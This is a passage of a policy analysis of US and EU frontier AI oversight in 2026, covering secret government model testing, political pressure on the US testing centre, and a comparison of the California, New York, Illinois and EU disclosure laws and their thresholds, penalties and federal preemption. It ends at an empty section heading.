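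The agencies finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline and briefed companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't check whether it was, because they don't know what the reviewers tested or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

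According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA covered models and information about their training and safety tests before deployment. The NSA's review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. The agency would have 30 days to complete it, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying.

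The bill also lets a developer deploy if the government misses the deadline. This prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it makes the safeguard depend on staffing. If four companies submitted models in one month and the NSA could test only two, the other two could be deployed untested. Such a law may achieve little unless the government hires testers before passing it.

### Secrecy and publication

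Some tests of AI models have to be secret. A useful test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon contains information that no government wants to publish, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well or badly on them. Security agencies have staff with security clearances, and Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace these agencies.

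But secrecy also excludes people who might notice a bad test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order has the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which matters when the review lasts at most 30 days, but it would catch some errors without revealing the tests to the public.

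The same paper recommends that NIST publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without published criteria a company that is turned down can't tell whether it was unqualified or out of favour. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes a similar argument about the whole framework. It supports withholding details useful to attackers, but argues against hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. That seems right to me for the general criteria, though publishing an exact threshold score could tempt developers to aim just below it.

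Until June, the US centre published assessments of what models could do and how they compared. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told it to stop while the administration implemented the executive order. Congress began asking about the halt in August. The agencies had finished the framework by then, but the centre was still publishing nothing in November, so the original reason no longer explains the halt.

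Public assessments would have helped during the dispute over Fable. Officials never formally explained the restrictions. Bailey (2026) notes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that anonymous officials pointed to Amazon's finding of a way around the model's safeguards. He adds that weaker models, publicly available since October 2025, had the same vulnerability. It may still have been more dangerous in Fable, because bypassing a more capable model's safeguards gives an attacker access to greater capabilities. A published comparison of the models could have shown how much more an attacker would gain from Fable, and given Anthropic something specific to fix or contest.

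A statute could make publication the default. For example, it might require the centre to publish a summary 60 days after each model's release unless its director gave a congressional committee written reasons for a delay. The summary would leave out working attack methods. Developers could no longer block publication of a bad result, so some might refuse voluntary testing. To get their full cooperation and still publish candid reports, a government might eventually have to make testing mandatory.

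### Pressure from the White House

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

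Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the change think closer contact with the president's staff could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

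The favourable reading has some merit, because in June the centre had tested Fable and few people with power seemed to care, whereas in Britain an AISI executive advises the prime minister directly. But the White House had also removed one director and stopped the public reports, and the critics worry that such actions will continue. A permanent director, a larger budget or a return to publishing would suggest that the new arrangement was meant to strengthen the centre, but none of these had appeared by November. The informality is itself a problem, because outsiders cannot tell who is allowed to order a change to a finding.

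One of the two intended supervisors, Cairncross, has since gone. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported in November that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him. A person familiar with the decision said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Davies has run cybersecurity at large companies, so she may understand the centre's technical work better than Cairncross did. The change also shows that an arrangement can shift quickly when it depends on who holds which post.

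Trump had meanwhile created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the name follows his September 29 order telling the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, one of its reported vice chairs is Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and so could ease the hiring rules. The group has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards for advanced models, which suggests a deadline in early 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's partner on the Great American AI Act, objects that the group lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

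The administration's latest step relies on checks inside the companies. On December 3, officials met signatories of September's voluntary safety pact. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. The companies' commitments do not define that role. Government testers could, for example, check a sample of the auditors' results using classified tests that the auditors do not have.

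Congress could give the centre some protection through a statute, multi-year funding and a fixed term for its director. After the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a fixed term may not stop a president from firing the director. A legal duty to publish would probably protect the centre better, since everyone can see when a report is missing. Oversight may also get stronger in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming Democratic committee chairs are promising a wide range of investigations into technology companies and policy. Those chairs will have subpoena power and could use it to seek the assessments the centre has withheld.

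### Helping developers with security

Security agencies can also use their intelligence about hostile hackers to help developers protect their models. Preventing the theft of a model's weights protects the public as well as the company. The agencies can warn a company that a foreign intelligence service is preparing an attack, test its defenses by trying to break into its systems with its permission, and help it investigate staff who may be working for another state.

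A rival can also copy part of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it may obtain through ordinary paid accounts. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have NIST develop guidance against foreign distillation campaigns and bring the industry together on cyber defence. Guidance could help companies recognise suspicious patterns of use across many accounts. It would be less useful against a patient copier who spreads requests thinly, and strict usage limits would inconvenience legitimate heavy users.

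Providing security help has drawbacks for the government. The public pays to protect the commercial secrets of some of the world's richest companies, so it would be reasonable to charge them for part of the help. Officials who spend months helping a company defend its systems may also become reluctant to criticise it, so there is reason to keep security advisers and model evaluators in separate teams. An institute that holds unreleased models or records of their weaknesses is itself a target. The June order addresses this risk by making access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but small agencies may struggle to meet them. If they can't, it is safer to leave the model weights with the developer.

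### Telling a working institute from a nominal one

An institute can have a name, a website and signed agreements and still make no difference to any model. An outsider can look for several things:

- **Fixes before release.** Developers' model cards sometimes say who found a vulnerability. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several that AISI had found, and none from the US centre. Companies choose whom to credit, so a single card proves little, but a pattern across companies is good evidence.
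- **Unwelcome reports.** An institute that publishes only when a foreign model does badly, or a domestic one does well, may be clearing its findings with someone. Long gaps in publication are a warning too, especially after a change of leadership.
- **Specific access terms.** A useful announcement gives the number of days, the version of the model and the right to publish. The word "partnership" commits nobody to anything.
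- **Specialists who stay.** The number of people who can run a test matters more than total headcount. A director's post that stays vacant for months makes it harder to recruit them.
- **Decisions that cite its tests.** When officials restrict or clear a model, they should be able to point to an evaluation and explain what it showed.

These signs can mislead when much of the work is secret. The US centre looks nominal by most of them, yet it still tests models internally, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI. In such cases, the best sign may be whether a legislative committee with security clearance regularly receives the full results and can question the people who produced them, without political appointees deciding what it sees.

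## Writing a disclosure law for frontier developers

A disclosure law puts less strain on a government than a testing programme does, because the developer runs the tests and writes up the results. Officials still have to read the disclosures, and drafters have to decide who must disclose, what the public sees and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Three US states and the European Union have made these choices in law. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first duties in Illinois's SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice details how to meet those that concern severe risks.

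The state laws share most of their wording. Long passages of the California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), reappear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. Because New York and Illinois copied so much, the places where they changed the California text are a fair guide to what their legislators thought it lacked.

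| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^25, as a presumption |
| Heavier duties fall on | developers with over $500 million in revenue | same | same | developers of any model with "systemic risk" |
| Who receives the safety plan | the public | the public | the public | the AI Office |
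| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Lead agency | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency | AI Office |
| Who can change the threshold | legislature | legislature | legislature | European Commission |

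### Why California settled on disclosure

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. For violations that led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation under SB 53.

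SB 53 dropped all of this, along with the proposed state board. It kept the published safety plan, whistleblower protections, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which depends on the legislature funding it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and meant to carry out the recommendations of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues.

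A ban on "unreasonable" risk requires somebody to decide what is reasonable, and in 2024 there were no agreed methods for measuring these risks. Bommasani and colleagues argued that early policy should produce the missing evidence. They cited the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had internal research on the harms of their products long before the public did, and earlier disclosure could have led to better policy. If developers have to publish how they assess risk, regulators can compare their methods and learn which ones work. A later legislature can then make those methods a standard.

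The tobacco comparison also shows a weakness in the argument, because a tobacco company required to publish a summary of its own research would probably have worded it carefully. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a company can still avoid embarrassing results by not running the test that would produce them. The argument also assumes there is enough time to learn from the disclosures before a serious accident, which is harder to believe after Mythos than it was in June 2025.

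New York made a similar retreat. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, which made New York the second state with a frontier safety law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The 2026 amendment then replaced the whole text and removed the ban. Disclosure requirements therefore survived after two governors had considered something stricter, which doesn't make them the wrong choice but is weak evidence that they are enough.

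### Which models and companies to cover

Coverage under the state laws depends on computation, which identifies a frontier model, and on revenue, which identifies the large developers that have heavier duties.

Engineers commonly estimate training computation with this formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust it. Here are two hypothetical models:

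- **Model A:** 6 × 400 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens = 7.2 × 10^25 operations
- **Model B:** 6 × 600 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens = 1.26 × 10^26 operations

Model B is above the states' threshold and Model A is below it. Both are above the EU's. Adding the revenue test gives these results for a developer whose only model is the one listed:

| Developer | Duties in the three states | Duties in the EU |
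|---|---|---|
| Model A, any revenue | none | full systemic-risk duties |
| Model B, $200 million in revenue | basic transparency report and incident reports, plus whistleblower rules in California and Illinois | full systemic-risk duties |
| Model B, $5 billion in revenue | all of the above, plus the framework, risk summaries and registration where required | full systemic-risk duties |

The state laws count computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as well as for the original training run. Another 3 × 10^25 operations of later training would bring Model A to 1.02 × 10^26, over the threshold, even if its size stayed the same. A developer near the threshold therefore has to keep a running total. The formula can also overstate that total if it includes all of a model's parameters, because many recent models use only a fraction of them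 for each token and only that fraction should be counted.

The definitions must also specify whose computation counts. Suppose a startup downloads Model B and fine-tunes it lightly. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing power, so their laws don't cover the startup. Illinois's definition omits those words and is slightly less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host a model or build applications on it are not frontier developers in New York. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

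Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever it is based. That includes practically every major developer in the world. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

The revenue test is easy to check against a company's accounts, and it spares small companies the cost of a compliance department. It includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid it by putting its models in a subsidiary. But it counts only revenue from the previous calendar year and excludes money from investors. A startup that raised $5 billion, trained Model B and sold nothing would have to publish its web address, the model's release date, the languages the model supports and a few similar facts, but not a risk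 assessment.

New York's original act would have covered that startup. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. A drafter could apply the heavier duties to any company that meets either test. That would add few companies, since hardly any spend $100 million on training, and it would close the gap where a dangerous model is most likely to come from a company with no public record.

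### Why fixed thresholds age

Legislators care about what a model can do, and a compute threshold is a proxy for that. The proxy becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If, for illustration, developers needed a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations when SB 53 came into force in January 2026 would take 10^26 a year later and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after that. The 2028 version would be as capable as a model the law covered in 2026, but its developer might have no obligations under the law.

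Distillation makes this worse because it cheaply gives a small model some of a large model's abilities. The original RAISE Act explicitly covered some distilled models, but the amended act does not.

The threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, companies far behind the frontier will be able to afford 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that a threshold can catch nonfrontier development while missing smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The revenue cutoff in the state laws reduces the first problem, since a small company that crosses 10^26 has only the lighter duties, but it doesn't address the second.

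Dollar thresholds have the same problem. On chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. That costs $111 million at $4 an hour and $56 million at $2 an hour. A law that covers only models costing over $100 million would therefore cover this model at the higher price but not at the lower one. Inflation has the opposite effect on the $500 million revenue threshold. None of the three states adjusts the figure, so it gradually covers smaller companies.

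One alternative is a relative threshold, such as any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew. However, developers might not know before training whether the law would apply, and a regulator would need reliable figures on a rival developer's secret training run to prove that it applied.

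A threshold based on test results would be closer to the real concern, but somebody has to run the tests first, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. For now, computation is probably the best starting point because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it is important that the law give someone the power to change the threshold.

### Who may change the definitions

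SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, how easily they can work that out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria closely follow the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who considered computation the most practical measure of a model's cost but recommended combining it with other measures.

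New York gave its new office more power. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements where they would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could require companies to share what they learned from an incident. But the act itself sets the 10^26 threshold and doesn't expressly allow the office to change it, so a rule lowering it would invite a lawsuit. The office can recommend changes in its yearly reports, which start in 2028. Similar reports start in Illinois in 2029.

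The EU's approach is much more flexible. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks.

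The flexibility to designate individual models deals with efficient small models far better than California's yearly report does, but officials could also use it to favour or punish a particular company. A US legislature worried about that could instead let an agency raise or lower the threshold for all companies at once, within a fixed range and after public comment. This would be harder to abuse than designating individual models, but also less useful.

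### What developers must publish

The main document SB 53 requires is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year.

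California doesn't set a minimum for any of these. A company could set its danger threshold very high, write that it uses outside assessors "where appropriate", and still have a framework that covers every required subject. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise adds legal risk and gives it a reason to be vague.

New York changed a few words to counter empty frameworks. Its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject. This gives the attorney general a basis for rejecting an empty framework, but the law defines neither term, and a court would have to decide how much detail is enough. A drafter could be more specific without dictating any safeguard, for example by requiring developers to name the tests they use, the result that would trigger each safeguard, and the job title of the person who can stop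 a release.

The state laws require a developer to publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 2 and not explain the change until March 31. Requiring publication before a change takes effect, except for urgent security fixes, would close this gap.

The second public document is the transparency report, due by the time a new frontier model is deployed. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card containing this information is enough, so companies that already publish good ones have little extra to do. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would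 make many models easier to compare.

Deployment means making the model available to a third party, even if the release isn't public. Giving a model to others mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to a small group of organisations probably would count, since they used it to secure their own software. A model that never leaves the company doesn't require a transparency report, however capable it is.

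In the EU, most of the detail goes to the regulator. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Under the Code's safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. They publish summarised versions only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets the act's requirements.

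The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together bring American regulation closer to the EU's. This is true of the subjects they cover, but the disclosures are meant for different audiences. A policymaker choosing between the models should first consider the agency that will receive the documents. A well-staffed regulator can do more with a full confidential report, but if the regulator is weak, publication at least lets researchers and journalists help examine the documents.

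### What only the government sees, and what companies may hide

The internal-use risk summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are the only routine information the state gets about a powerful system before its release. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a California developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing. New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the alternative, a small change that prevents a company from deciding on its own to report only once every two years.

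Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, this definition would not require the developer to tell the state until someone had been hurt, when a warning would be much less useful. A better definition would cover any confirmed theft of the weights.

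New York and Illinois add a register. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement there that identifies its owners and gives contacts for officials. Unlike a licensing authority, the agencies have no stated power to refuse a statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. They can use the register to see which developers the law covers. California has no such list and largely depends on companies to identify themselves.

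Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the three states requires companies to send the unredacted framework to an agency automatically. An official who suspects a company of using "trade secrets" to hide an embarrassing test result would have to seek the original, perhaps through an investigation by the attorney general. Illinois improves on this by giving the outside auditor access to the unredacted versions. The EU Code goes further and gives the AI Office the unredacted framework from the start.

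Copying another state's law can introduce drafting errors. New York meant to copy California's public-records exemption for the internal-use summaries, but it moved the duty to submit them into a different section and left the exemption citing the old one. Illinois similarly exempts employee reports made under its Section 30, although its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Courts would probably read both provisions as the legislatures intended. Until a court does, a company can argue for withholding detail because the state might have to release it.

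### Penalties and enforcement

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of revenue would be $600 million for the same company. New York originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Fines this small won't persuade a large developer to delay a valuable release, and the state laws mostly rely on the embarrassment of being sued by a state.

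The total penalty could depend more on how violations are counted than on the maximum for each one. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a framework missing for 90 days is one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million. The federal draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 settled this by setting the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. New York and Illinois use a daily rate only for the register, at $1,000 a day. A company that ignored the register for a year could owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees.

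In all three states, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but these laws set no fine if it fails to. Other statutes, such as those on unfair business practices, might apply. A drafter who wants small developers to comply should set a lower penalty for them rather than rely on other laws.

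Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits based on violations of their acts. This protects developers from opportunistic claims, but an attorney general with other priorities can leave the law unenforced. None of the three laws lets officials halt a model. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order it off the market, but an American law that included this power would be more than a disclosure law.

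The choice of agency affects how much anyone learns from the reports. California and Illinois chose emergency management agencies, whose staff know how to coordinate a response but have no particular background in AI. New York put its office in the department that supervises banks and insurers. That department already enforces cybersecurity rules against large companies, which is closer to the work required, and it will have rulemaking power. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. If an office cost $5 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $625,000, a trivial amount for any of them. California's law has no fee, so its office has to compete for funding with wildfire and earthquake programs.

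### The federal contest

Since 2025, the technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to replace state AI laws with a national policy. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

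President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was stalled by May 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), maintains that neither a president nor an agency statement can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He is right about the executive order, because preemption must rest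 on the Constitution, a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised.

Political pressure worked better than legal pressure in Utah. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a disclosure law that used California's thresholds and also required companies to publish child-protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate calling it an "unfixable bill", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. In Illinois, where legislators had less reason to please the White House, SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

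The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 4, would have given large developers federal duties much like California's, with licensed auditors checking them twice a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. The draft would have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and also California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. Unions and consumer groups opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the ban to challenge a much wider range of state measures in court.

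Obernolte and Trahan answered part of this criticism with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Other clauses protect state laws on children, state purchasing and the use of AI. A court could read the word "new" as sparing state laws already in force or as overriding any that go beyond the federal duties.

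On November 19, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the section a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on November 29 that she had not released the full text.

### One national standard or several

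The industry's main argument is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants requirements that a company can follow in all 50 states, and says inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. The CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate based on the association's own assumptions.

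That estimate has little to do with frontier disclosure, whatever it is worth for AI laws in general. When the association made the estimate in November, it had counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and SB 53 would have been the only frontier law among them. The three state frontier laws use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and they exempt small businesses from the heavier duties. A developer can comply in all three states by writing one detailed framework for New York, adding the Illinois audit and reporting every incident within 72 hours. The extra burden is duplicate registrations, fees and reports, which are a minor nuisance for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

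Other arguments for a national standard are stronger. A catastrophe would cross state borders, and only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to judge some of the risks. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that catastrophic risk is a federal matter (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A national law would also cover people in the 47 states that have no frontier law, and one federal office could compare incidents that each state agency might see only in part. Delay would also be a problem. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May that preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws that differ from each other (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

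These arguments support a federal law, but they don't show that it should stop states from going further. The case against a ceiling is that Congress rarely returns to a subject, while AI changes quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a panel on December 1. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and a ceiling enacted in 2025 would have prevented that. Under the June draft, the federal duties would also have expired with the freeze after three years, so unless Congress renewed the federal law, states would have had to rebuild their own from nothing.

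A federal floor lets states keep experimenting but gives up uniformity, which the industry wants most. It also needs a method for deciding which law is more protective. Reporting within 72 hours is clearly stricter than reporting within 15 days. But if a federal law required two confidential audits a year and a state required one audit with a published report, neither would be clearly stricter, and a company could spend years arguing about it in court. The bill could avoid much of this litigation by comparing one duty at a time and letting any state duty stand if a company can comply with both it and the federal one.

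The state laws already contain another way to reduce duplication. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. These clauses give companies most of the benefit of a single standard without taking any power from the states, and they give Congress a reason to pass a strong law. Companies would still have to meet any future state duties that no federal rule matches.

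### Whether the federal government could run such a law

A national standard would move the work to the federal government, which may not be ready for it. Critics of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal frontier law say its duties depend on capacities the government lacks. The same objection applies to the congressional proposals. Under the June draft, the federal testing centre would license the auditors and oversee their work. If eight companies each had two audits a year, its staff would have to examine 16 long technical reports a year, as well as test models and decide which auditors were competent. Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million a year that the draft authorised for the centre.

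The objection is strongest against duties that require an official's judgment, such as licensing an auditor, and weak against publication, since a company can put a framework on its website whether or not the government has hired anyone. A federal law could therefore phase in the duties. Publication and the ban on false statements could begin at once, confidential reports once the centre has a secure system and people to read them, and licensed audits after that. Illinois has a similar schedule, with registration in 2027 and the framework and audit duties in 2028.

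If Congress displaced the state laws on the first day and the federal office took two years to become useful, nobody would oversee the developers in between. A drafter can prevent this by making preemption depend on a public finding that the federal programme is operating, naming the official responsible for that finding, and letting states challenge it in court.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Senate will have 56 Democrats, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto any bill that Congress passes. In the states, Democrats took full control of six more governments in November. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill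 in the coming session.

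## Checking that disclosures are true and useful

California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, long enough to see what companies write and what happens when someone objects. A framework changes a company's behaviour only if somebody reads it, can judge whether it is adequate and true, and has some way to reward or punish the company. *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compare disclosure policies across many fields, adds that the company must also notice the reaction and decide it is better off changing course than putting up with it.

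Readers differ a lot in how they can act on a disclosure. A bank choosing a model can buy from a rival, an attorney general can sue, and a journalist can embarrass the company. Someone who might die in an AI-assisted biological attack can do very little. SB 53 exists mainly to protect people in that position, who depend on other readers to act for them.

### Where the process fails

Even an expert can't show that a company broke a promise to act "where appropriate". Selective results are harder to spot than vague promises, because every published figure can be accurate. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and any one test has a 50 percent chance of detecting it. If a developer runs four independent tests and publishes them all, there is about a 6 percent chance (0.5^4) that all four miss the ability and it reports an all-clear. If it publishes only the most reassuring result, that chance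 rises to 94 percent (1 − 0.5^4). SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, but an official would first have to learn that the other three tests existed. Requiring developers to list every test they ran, including abandoned ones, would help more than requiring them to summarise the results.

Redaction can hide the same information legally, and the emergency office that receives California's confidential reports may have nobody able to judge them.

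Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. That is true, though in 2025 there was no agreed method of proof for the statute to require. The criticism is a good argument for outside checks, but a weaker one against publishing the descriptions.

### What developers have published

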